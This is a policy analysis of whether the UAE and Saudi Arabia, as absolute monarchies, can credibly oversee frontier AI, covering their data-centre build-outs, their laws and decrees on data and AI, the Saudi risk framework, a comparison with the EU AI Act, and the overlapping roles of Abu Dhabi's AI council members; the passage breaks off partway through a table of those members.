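# Can absolute monarchies credibly oversee frontier AI? The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

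## What would credible oversight require, and what kind of states are these?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. Both governments are putting oil money into artificial intelligence, and since 2025 mainly into data centres, the warehouses of specialised chips on which AI models run. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, calls this a hedge because oil will bring in less money and influence in future, and computing power might make up for some of the loss. American companies supply the chips, and several American companies are among the intended customers. If the plans succeed, some of the world's most capable AI systems will run in countries where no elected body can block an ordinary law.

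People disagree about whether that is bad, and how bad. Supporters of the build-out think a ruler who legislates by decree can regulate a fast-moving technology faster and more firmly than a parliament can. Critics reply that such a ruler faces no independent court, free newspaper or campaign group, so his regulators will look only where he wants them to. "AI in the Gulf" covers several things that need different kinds of oversight, though both camps tend to discuss it as one.

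### What the two countries host

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the computing sites where companies train or run them. Training is the long, expensive process that produces a model. Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference. Compute is shorthand for the chips and data centres that both need.

A state can host a developer that trains its own models, a foreign company that comes to train there, or foreign models that were trained elsewhere and only run locally. A government can oversee a domestic developer most fully, because its law reaches the staff, the plans and the finished model. When a foreign company trains a model in the country, the government controls the building and the power supply, but the people who decide what to train may be in San Francisco. It can see how much electricity the chips use, but not what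 the model is learning to do. When foreign models only run in the country, the main training decisions have already been made, and the local concerns are who uses the model, for what, and whether anyone can steal it.

As of December 2026, both countries have their own AI developers, though none at the frontier. There is no public evidence yet of a foreign company training a frontier model in either country, but both have agreed to build sites where one could be trained.

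The Emirati models belong to two families, Falcon and K2. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, develops Falcon; Soliman dates two recent versions, Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1, to 2025. K2 comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute released six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The largest has 375 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It scored 47 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

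That is a big jump, but the *K2-Horizon* technical report (Xing, 2026) compares the models with strong open models "of their size", not with the best that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sell. K2 is more interesting for oversight because the institute releases so much of it. Xing lists training data, logs, code and intermediate versions of the models among the released material, so an outsider can in principle retrace how the developers made them. The data came late, however, and Cornelißen (2026) found in *K2 Horizon* that it was still missing the day after the launch. Cornelißen also notes that the institute works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. An Emirati model could therefore be trained abroad, and a regulator in Abu Dhabi who inspected only local data centres could miss it.

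People in the industry measure data centres by electrical power. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly enough for a city like San Diego, according to *Data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. The group tracks 99 AI sites worldwide, which together draw up to 20.4 GW, including cooling.

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The full campus would equal about a quarter of the total capacity on Epoch AI's list today. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building the 1 GW phase, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and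 Oracle will operate it, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that 200 MW would go live in 2026.

Only two buildings of the campus exist so far. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported in early December 2026 that they were complete, along with the shell of the first 200 MW. They are not yet in service. The site is entering commissioning, the testing phase before real use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry dated 23 November, put running capacity at zero and projected the full gigawatt for about January 2028. By then the cluster should hold the equivalent of two million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. The projection deserves some caution because the newest satellite image behind it was a year old.

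Plans for the other four gigawatts are less definite. After Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states during the war that began in February 2026, Emirati officials began to reconsider building a single campus that would be an enormous target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters about the revision, and four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review. Inspectors would find several hardened sites, some of them underground, harder to watch than one campus.

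Running other people's models requires far less than any of this. Amazon already rents out computing from data centres in the UAE, and running a finished model is an ordinary use of such a cloud. Iranian strikes damaged two of these data centres in March.

Saudi Arabia started later and has announced more computing capacity than it has put into operation. Its home-grown Arabic language model, ALLaM, now belongs to Humain, the national AI company. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. Humain aims for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. All the data centres in the kingdom, including those not built for AI, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures in Hancock (2026), *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*.

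Some of Humain's equipment is already working. The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its systems were live in the kingdom and that customers were using them for training and inference. It did not give their capacity in megawatts, but it described a plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027. A cluster of Nvidia chips also runs work for the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, though Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* describes the cluster as a small fraction of what Humain has promised. In 2025 Humain's chief executive expected sites of up to 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). In October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

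The rest is under construction or only planned, and the published figures sometimes conflict. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives the capacity of the campus at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, as 1.5 GW. Seven weeks later, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gave it as 360 MW, opening in phases from late 2027. The smaller figure may cover only the early phases.

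Two of the Saudi plans directly involve foreign AI companies. Humain plans to set aside 50 MW of new Nvidia capacity for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It also has a framework agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a site of at least 500 MW. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reported the agreement together with a plan to deploy xAI's Grok models across the country. The announcement, reproduced in Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, mentions training frontier models as well as running them. A framework agreement is still far from a finished data center, but if xAI follows through, a foreign developer will be making frontier models in Saudi Arabia.

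### Four questions for an overseer

Overseeing AI means finding out what a developer or operator is doing, judging the danger, and being able to stop it. Oversight is credible when outsiders have reason to believe in it beyond the overseer's own word. If a regulator works in secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is diligent or negligent. The outsiders who need convincing include people in other countries, because a model stolen from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, or used there to attack computer networks, can do harm anywhere.

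Whether a given arrangement is credible comes down to four questions.

1. **Can the overseer find out what is happening?** It needs engineers who understand the systems, a right to enter and ask for records, and people inside the company who will talk when the records are wrong.
2. **Is it free of the interests it oversees?** An official whose minister, budget or career depends on the data centre's success has a reason not to find anything.
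3. **Can it stop a powerful owner?** A legal power to halt a training run is worth little if nobody would dare to use it against the people who own the chips.
4. **Can outsiders check that it did?** They might read published findings, follow a court case, send inspectors of their own, or hear about it from a reporter.

No government can easily answer yes to all four questions for frontier AI, so it would be unfair to hold the Gulf states to a perfect standard. But the two camps focus on different questions. Supporters of monarchical speed mostly point to stopping power, arguing that a ruler can shut a data centre in an afternoon, while critics mostly question independence and outside checking. Both could be right. A ruler may have the power to close a dangerous site but not want to use it because the site belongs to him.

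### The Emirati federation

An absolute monarchy is a state whose ruler makes and changes law without needing the consent of an elected body. The UAE is an unusual one because it has seven hereditary rulers, one for each emirate. The federal constitution of 1971, provisional until 1996, joins the emirates under a Supreme Council of all seven rulers, which Article 46 makes the highest federal authority. Each ruler has one vote, but under Article 49 substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The rulers elect one of their number president for a five-year term, and they have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate.

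The Federal National Council is the body that most resembles a parliament. The rulers appoint half of its forty members, and since 2006 an electoral college chosen by the rulers' offices has elected the other half.

Article 110 lays down the ordinary path of a federal law:

- The cabinet drafts a bill and sends it to the Federal National Council, which may pass, amend or reject it.
- The bill then goes to the president and the Supreme Council for ratification, and the president signs it.
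- If the Federal National Council has rejected the bill, or amended it in a way the rulers dislike, they can send it back. If it holds its ground, the president can issue the law anyway once the Supreme Council has ratified it.

So the Federal National Council can delay a law by refusing it, but cannot block it. It has more power only over constitutional amendments, which under Article 144 need the votes of two thirds of the members present.

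The UAE also has a shorter path, which is what people usually mean by rule by decree there. When an urgent matter arises between sessions of the Supreme Council, Article 113 lets the president and the cabinet together issue a decree-law, which takes effect like any other law. They must put it before the Supreme Council within a week, and if the rulers approve it, the Federal National Council is simply told at its next meeting. The drafters wrote this for emergencies, but governments have come to use it for routine business, such as the country's personal data law (Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021).

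Each emirate keeps every power that the constitution does not give to the federation (Articles 116 and 122). Defence, foreign affairs and telecommunications are federal. The two lists of federal powers date from 1971 and do not mention computing. Within Abu Dhabi the ruler issues laws in his own name, and in January 2024 he used such a law to create the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), the emirate's body for AI policy and investment. The AI and Data Authority, which the government announced in June 2026, is a federal body. On paper, a data centre in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to two governments, but Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed heads both.

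The federation does limit his power, since he cannot pass a federal law without the support of Dubai and three other emirates. But the rulers of those emirates are also unelected monarchs, so voters have no part in that check.

### The Saudi kingdom

Saudi Arabia has one ruler. Under Article 1 of the Basic Law of Governance, which King Fahd issued in March 1992, its constitution is the Quran and the Sunna, the example of the Prophet. In practice, the Basic Law itself serves as a constitution. Article 5 keeps the throne among the descendants of the kingdom's founder, Abdulaziz. Article 44 distinguishes judicial, executive and regulatory authorities but makes the king the final point of reference for all three. The king can even reassign an office that the Basic Law gives him. Article 56 makes the king prime minister, but in 2022 King Salman gave that post to his son, Crown Prince Mohammed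 bin Salman, by royal order.

The consultative assembly, the Shura Council, has a chairman and 150 members. The king appoints all of them for four-year terms, and under Article 68 of the Basic Law he can dissolve the council and form a new one.

A Saudi law normally starts as a draft from a ministry or agency, which the cabinet and the Shura Council each consider. Under Article 17 of the 1992 Shura Council Law, the text goes to the king for approval if the two bodies agree. If they disagree, the Shura Council reconsiders it, and then the king decides as he sees fit. The king issues the law by royal decree, which Article 70 of the Basic Law requires for any new law or amendment. It takes effect on publication in the official gazette unless the law sets another date. Saudi Arabia issued its personal data law this way in September 2021.

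A royal order is simpler still, because it needs only the king, not the cabinet or the Shura Council. A royal order of August 2019 created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which both promotes and regulates AI in the kingdom. An earlier royal order established the Basic Law, and Article 83 of that law allows amendments only by the same means. A Saudi king can therefore amend the Basic Law alone, whereas an Emirati president who wanted to change the constitution would need the support of at least four other rulers and two thirds of the Federal National Council's votes.

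## Does rule by decree produce faster and better AI regulation?

A ruler who needs no parliament's consent can put a new law into effect within days. That speed could help with AI, because developers release new models every few months and a parliament can spend years on a single bill. But a law does not regulate anyone until someone writes the detailed rules, an agency hires people who can apply them, and the agency penalises an offender. Since 2021 the Emirati and Saudi governments have issued enough measures on data and AI to show which of these steps rule by decree speeds up.

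### The case for speed

*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, puts leadership first among the reasons the Gulf states matter in AI. Alexander credits their rulers with a capacity for "rapid and bold decision-making", which he traces to oil. Oil income swings with the price, so these governments have often had to raise production or slash spending at short notice. They also plan decades ahead because oil runs out. Highly centralised monarchies can both react quickly and plan far ahead without much argument.

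According to Alexander, the habit worked well in AI. The UAE appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, a move some people mocked as premature. Saudi Arabia created SDAIA two years later. When AI began to cost more than G42 could raise, G42 and one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds formed MGX, an investment company that aims for a $100 billion portfolio.

Alexander acknowledges that the system's weakness is its dependence on the judgment of a few officials and royals, who can sink money into unproductive projects or suddenly reverse a policy. Concentrated power also does not guarantee speed. Kuwait has resources similar to its neighbours' but had no national AI strategy until 2024. Alexander attributes such differences partly to how much attention each country's leaders gave AI.

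His examples are companies, funds, strategies and a ministry. He uses them to explain why the Gulf states build quickly, and he does not claim that these states regulate well. Anyone who extends his argument to oversight has to assume that a ruler who can launch an AI company in a few months will restrain one just as fast.

In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Emirati AI minister, Omar Al Olama, by video link to a summit in Dubai that the UAE could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products on real users for a limited time, under relaxed rules and a regulator's supervision. Altman argued that nobody can get all the rules right "in a vacuum". If one country let its people live with new AI first, everybody could see what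 went wrong, and the UAE could then help lead the discussion of global rules. Al Olama welcomed the idea, saying "It is something we are going to push for," according to World Governments Summit's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*.

Altman was courting Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture at the time, so he had a motive to flatter his hosts. The idea is still worth considering because regulators do learn from trials, but a sandbox has to contain the experiment. If a payments app fails in a trial, some customers in one city lose money, but a model that is good at breaking into computer networks can hurt people on other continents. The rest of the world can also learn from the trial only if somebody publishes the failures.

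Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, agreed that the UAE's political system gives its AI companies an edge. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, she argued that the state gives companies data that Western firms would struggle to get, such as anonymised hospital records, and then regulates them leniently. Authoritarian countries have laws on privacy and intellectual property, she wrote, but the goal of promoting AI "often takes precedence, resulting in lax enforcement". On this view, Altman's sandbox is attractive because the rules are loose, and a democracy could not copy it.

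Zhang's best evidence comes from China, where David Yang and his co-authors found that AI firms with government contracts, which bring access to data, tend to be more innovative. For the UAE, she offers examples but no measurements. But her claim is easy to test. If she is right, the two monarchies should have respectable laws that nobody enforces.

Another argument for decree power is safety, mainly because it allows a faster response to emergencies. Suppose testers discover, halfway through training, that a model has become far better at attacking computer networks than anyone expected. In a democracy, an agency may have to find a legal basis for stepping in, notify the company and defend the decision in court while training continues. In Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, one order could stop the run within hours. This speed matters if AI could become dangerous abruptly, because even a good law is no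 help if it takes effect too late.

### What became of the measures

The table follows ten measures from announcement towards enforcement, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | How far it has got | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UAE** | | | |
| Personal data law (2021) | In force since January 2022; implementing regulations still missing in June 2026 | Private companies outside certain free zones | No regulator clearly in charge |
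| Emirates Data Office (2021) | Never fully operational | Nobody in practice | None |
| Plan to move half of federal services to AI agents within two years | Under way | A target for the government itself | Does not apply |
| AI and Data Authority (June 2026) | Announced, with a chairman | Federal bodies; power over companies unclear | None known |
| Decree-law on AI in federal bodies (December 2026) | Issued; cabinet rules still to come | Federal bodies and those who carry out tasks for them | Too new |
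| **Saudi Arabia** | | | |
| Personal data law (2021) | In force, after amendment and a grace period | Organisations that process personal data | 48 decisions with penalties |
| Global AI Hub Law (April 2025) | Draft | Nobody | None |
| Responsible AI Policy (April 2026) | Draft; consultation closed in May 2026 | Nobody yet | None |
| National AI Risk Management Framework (July 2026) | Adopted | Nobody; it is guidance | None |
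| Copyright Law (2026) | Law | Its AI clause is a permission for developers | Does not apply |

The two data laws are the most useful entries because they are old enough to judge and were issued in the same month. Three Clyde & Co lawyers, quoted by the privacy blogger Dissent (2021) in *Saudi Arabia issues personal data protection law*, dated the Saudi royal decree to 16 September 2021. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE* dates the Emirati decree-law to 26 September. Both rulers could legislate without a parliament, but events after the two laws were issued differed completely.

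The UAE cabinet was supposed to publish the regulations implementing the data protection law within six months, but they were still missing in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The regulations should settle when a company may process personal data, how people can exercise their rights, when data may leave the country and how companies must report a breach. DLA Piper adds that organisations get a further six months once the regulations appear, so that grace period has not begun. It also remains unclear which authority supervises private companies. The obvious candidate was the Emirates Data Office, which Morgan Lewis describes as formally announced but never fully operational. Companies on the Emirati mainland therefore face little risk if they break the law, five years after it was issued.

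The law would leave a large gap even if it worked, because it exempts government bodies that process personal data.

Saudi Arabia also started slowly. The government postponed its data protection law, amended it in March 2023 to loosen the limits on sending data abroad, and gave organisations until September 2024 to comply. After the grace period, special committees under SDAIA began hearing complaints and imposing penalties, according to Riyadh Daily's *Specialized Committees Consider Personal Data Protection Law Violations in Saudi Arabia*. Riyadh Daily later reported 48 decisions against organisations that had, among other things, disclosed data without legal justification, failed to protect it or sent people advertising without their consent. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the penalties included warnings and fines.

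So Zhang's prediction fits one country better than the other. The Saudi government passed a law and then enforced it against some violators. But the official statements list the kinds of violation without naming the violators, so outsiders can't tell whether any were state-linked companies. The maximum fine is 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), doubled for repeat offenders, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). Alexander puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $10 billion to $20 billion or more, so a company that can afford one would barely notice the fine.

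Decree power cannot explain the difference between the two countries, because both had it. A more likely explanation is that Saudi Arabia had an agency with a mandate and people to carry it out, while the UAE announced an agency and left it unfinished. Decree power saved Saudi Arabia time at the drafting stage, but probably not afterward. The European Union's data protection regulation took more than four years to negotiate, from 2012 to 2016, and applied two years later. Saudi Arabia skipped the negotiation and then needed three years to get from decree to full compliance, though European countries had a head start because they had run data protection agencies for decades.

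The UAE has working data regulators only in two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and the Abu Dhabi Global Market. Each zone has its own commercial laws and its own data commissioner, whose authority ends at the zone's boundary. Morgan Lewis says both commissioners actively issue decisions, sanction companies and explain how they interpret the rules. In 2026, the Dubai zone gave firms 30 days to comment on new AI and data rules (Dayanand, 2026, *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*). A month is quick by European standards but still lets people object.

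### The Emirati authority and the December decree-law

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a new federal institution, the AI and Data Authority, in response to the muddle over data. It reports directly to the cabinet and takes over the work of the AI minister's office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the data office that had never got going. Al Olama, the minister who had welcomed Altman's sandbox, became its chairman.

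Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* sets out the mandate of the Authority, which will lead the national AI strategy, propose legislation, run data platforms, set standards and support cybersecurity. It will also work to raise the digital economy's contribution to GDP, which could conflict with its role as a regulator. Its compliance role covers "federal entities", meaning government bodies. The announcement does not mention testing models, inspecting data centres or stopping a training run.

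The law firm Al Tamimi & Company writes that the Authority's practical importance depends on whether it gets any rule-making, supervisory or enforcement powers. The firm adds that the UAE has no standalone federal law on AI, so companies face a patchwork of laws that includes the cybercrime law and the penal code. Morgan Lewis is more hopeful. It expects the Authority to finish the data regulations and thinks the structure for doing so is in place for the first time. It may be right, because it is harder for a single body with a minister in charge to excuse delays than for three bodies with overlapping jobs.

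The government has been much quicker to adopt AI in its own work. It plans to move half of federal services to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within two years. On 25 November 2026 the cabinet reviewed plans for Mira, an AI assistant due to reach all users of government services from March 2027. It also approved FedAI, a shared infrastructure for such assistants, that day. A decree-law on the use of AI in federal bodies followed two weeks later. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) describes all three.

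The decree-law is a good example of what decree power can do. This one law permits every federal body to use AI to help make decisions. Without it, ministries might have had to amend one statute after another. It also contains real safeguards. Software may not take over a decision that the law leaves to an official's discretion. Each body must assess the risks before and during use, arrange human oversight to match them, and tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision that affects them legally.

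The Arabic report, Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), adds two limits on the decree-law's scope. The decree-law excludes tools that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions and cannot act independently. That seems sensible, because an agent can do damage before anyone has read its output. It also excludes the use of AI by private companies and in the free zones, so it would not apply if G42 trained a frontier model. The cabinet still has to write the general rules on how federal bodies use and supervise AI, and the data law got stuck at the same step.

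### The Saudi drafts and the risk framework

Saudi Arabia has published more about AI risk than the UAE has, though little of it is binding. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* finds no AI-specific law and no formal process to enact one. The draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would create "data embassies", sites in the kingdom where foreign entities could keep data under their own countries' laws. It would not regulate AI systems, and CMS lists it as still a draft. The 2026 Copyright Law is final, but it frees AI developers from a restriction by making an exception for training.

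The draft Responsible AI Policy, which SDAIA opened for comment on 3 April 2026, is more promising. Private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificates every year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Compliance would become mandatory in phases, starting with large companies and high-risk sectors. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) describes four tiers of risk, from low to critical, with audits for high-risk systems and duties to test models and monitor their performance.

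Oversight would improve if SDAIA adopted the draft and applied it even to Humain, because SDAIA would then know who was developing AI in the kingdom and could send auditors. But Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists nothing after the consultation closed on 3 May. Access Partnership also cautions that the policy is not an AI-specific law, so it is unclear what SDAIA could do to a large company that ignored it.

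SDAIA adopted the National AI Risk Management Framework, although sources disagree about when. The law firm Gowling WLG says SDAIA published it in April 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* dates its adoption to 14 July. July is the better date for the final version, because the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an American government notice, describes an earlier draft that was open for public comment, and the April date may refer to a pre-adoption version.

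The framework nominally applies to every government and private organisation in the kingdom, and it explicitly covers general-purpose models. But Gowling WLG calls it a flexible guide and says it sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. Each organisation describes its own system, lists and scores the risks, decides how to handle them and continues monitoring. It also makes the final decision to approve, restrict or stop the system. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that SDAIA has promoted the framework at a forum for more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private entities.

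This is the only one of the ten measures whose published descriptions come close to covering the dangers of frontier models. Like the AI safety literature, it lists risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and problems caused by several systems working together. It also warns that large models can show unexpected new abilities.

The scoring is less reassuring. An organisation rates the likelihood of a harm from 1 to 4 and its impact from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two:

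$$\text{risk level} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{impact}$$

A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% a year, and a likelihood of 4 means 50% or more. An impact of 4 is catastrophic, a level that covers threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. Scores of 3 to 6 count as medium, 8 to 12 as high, and only a score of 16 counts as catastrophic.

A model with a 0.9% chance each year of causing a catastrophe scores 4 (likelihood 1 × impact 4), a medium risk. A nuisance that is almost certain to happen but does little harm also scores 4 (likelihood 4 × impact 1). The framework's worked example is a tool that helps civil servants draft internal reports, and all eight of its risks are rated medium too. A catastrophe reaches the top band only if it is at least 50% likely. The highest impact grade covers both a big data leak and mass casualties.

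The worry about frontier AI is mostly about unlikely but enormous harms, which this grid rates about the same as typing errors. The flaw is not specifically Saudi, since organisations all over the world use similar grids, and the grid is probably fine for a hospital's scheduling software.

Other binding rules do apply to Saudi data centres. According to CMS, the National Cybersecurity Authority enforces security controls, the communications regulator oversees cloud services and data centres, and both check compliance. These rules could make it harder to steal a model, but they do not address whether the model should exist.

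### The European comparison

The EU's AI Act is an example of how a slow democratic process regulates the same technology. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

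The rest of the timetable has slipped. A code of practice to help model developers comply was due in May 2025 and came out in July. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, less than sixteen months after the law entered into force, the Commission that drafted it proposed postponing those rules until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

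A supporter of decree power can fairly say that this is inefficient, and that a ruler who dislikes a clause can fix it much faster. In 2023, for example, the Saudi government amended its data law before it had penalised anyone under it. But that amendment loosened the law, and nobody has yet produced an example of a Gulf state quickly correcting a law to make it stricter.

Europe's five years of work produced specific rules for developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Neither Gulf state has anything comparable, even in draft.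 The UAE has been waiting for the regulations under its data law for nearly as long as the EU took to write, pass and start enforcing its first rules for frontier models.

The Gulf states can't fairly be blamed for lacking rules on frontier training when, as far as anyone knows, no frontier developer trains models there yet. They may also gain by waiting, since they can copy what works in Europe and skip what doesn't. But both governments have agreed to host sites where frontier training would be possible, and they started building before they had the rules.

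### Why promotion is faster

Both governments have been quicker to expand AI than to regulate it. The Abu Dhabi campus went from announcement to its first two complete buildings in about a year and a half, despite a war, but in June 2026 the regulations under the data law were four years late. In Saudi Arabia, Humain went from launch to working AMD systems in fifteen months, while the policy that would require it to register with SDAIA was still a draft.

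Most countries are slower to restrain AI than to promote it, so the gap alone is weak evidence about monarchies. But supporters claimed that decree power would close the gap, and so far it hasn't. One reason is that a ruler can launch a company by signing a document and moving money, while restraining one requires officials to write hundreds of provisions and apply them for years, long after the ruler's attention has shifted.

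Rule-making also needs people who can complain when it stalls. When the European Commission misses a deadline in the AI Act, members of the European Parliament can question it in public and campaign groups can protest. The Parliament can also take the Commission to court for failing to act. When the Emirati cabinet missed the six-month deadline in its own data law, the Federal National Council could not compel it to publish anything.

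Officials in the Gulf might answer that they chose light rules deliberately. Al Olama has embraced the phrase "hub for pragmatic regulation", and a country that wants to attract AI companies has good reason not to scare them. This is a plausible description of policy, but officials who offer it concede the critics' main point, that these states regulate only as fast as their rulers want.

### Could one order stop a training run?

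Decree power looks best in an emergency, because nobody has to write regulations first, and here its supporters are partly right. Either government could cut the electricity to a data centre, and the company using it would have no realistic hope of a court overruling the order. In the EU, the Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, but the AI Act does not let it shut down a training run in progress.

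Rule by decree has a smaller speed advantage over democracies than it seems to, because democratic regulators can also act without waiting for parliament. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored the service in late April after making changes. The order applied to a product in use rather than a training run, and a decree could have been issued in an afternoon. Still, a modest-sized independent agency stopped ChatGPT across a whole country under a law written before ChatGPT existed.

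A ruler who can halt a training run also needs to learn when he should. None of the ten measures, as published or described so far, requires a developer to tell either government that a large training run has begun, test the model for dangerous abilities during training, or report the results. None names an official who should recommend a halt or specifies what kind of finding would justify one. The ruler therefore depends on someone choosing to bring him bad news about a project he has funded, and if he does halt the run, he can restart it at any time.

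A decree only works on what is still in the country. The developers of the K2 models work partly abroad, and they publish the models' weights, the files needed to run them. Abu Dhabi cannot take those files back once people have downloaded them.

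## Who oversees AI in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and what else do they control?

Even if a ruler could stop a training run with one order, his willingness to do so would depend partly on what he and his officials would lose, and in both countries they would lose a lot. The men who lead the bodies that regulate AI also run national security, and they chair the companies that build the data centres and the funds that invest in AI developers.

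### Abu Dhabi's council and its chairman

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the Emirati president. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) describes him as overseeing sovereign wealth, AI investments and national security. He was still the UAE's national security adviser on 6 November 2026, when the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad reported his meeting with his British counterpart, Jonathan Powell. Two weeks earlier he had discussed business with a co-founder of the American investment firm General Catalyst, according to The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026).

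He chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council (the AIATC), the investment fund MGX and the AI company G42. He led a council meeting on 6 October 2026 and an MGX board meeting on 19 October. The evidence that he chairs G42 is older. According to Alexander, he formed the company in 2018, and the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX names him as G42's chairman in a survey of Gulf AI investment from around 2025.

G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus. It and MGX also own Khazna, which, as Alexander notes, operates most of the UAE's data centres. If the council sent inspectors into an Emirati data centre, the site would probably belong to the council's own chairman.

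The council's founding law makes it responsible for regulating and overseeing AI projects, research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate, according to Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025). The president has since reconstituted the council. Lawyers writing for the legal directory Chambers connect its renewed mandate to the plan to make Abu Dhabi the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. They expect the council to help roll out the technology and find gaps in the law.

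So far, the council's promotion of AI is easier to see than its oversight. A state news agency report in Al Bayan calls the council the emirate's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research. At the October meeting, the members reviewed the campus, research, recruitment, open-source models and the AI-native government. The published account has nothing about dangerous capabilities, security or accidents, though the members may have discussed them privately.

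Eleven people attended as officers or members of the council. Eight of them hold other posts that bear directly on what it oversees:

| On the council | What else he does |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman | National security adviser; chairs MGX and G42 |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, deputy chairman | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi and chairman of its Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary-general | Chief executive of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund; took part in MGX's October board meeting |
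| Jassem Al Zaabi | Took part in MGX's October board meeting |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42; took part in MGX's October board meeting |
| Sultan Al Jaber | Head of ADNOC, the state oil company; federal industry minister |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Runs the research council whose institute develops the Falcon models |
| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Heads the department that is bringing AI into Abu Dhabi's government |

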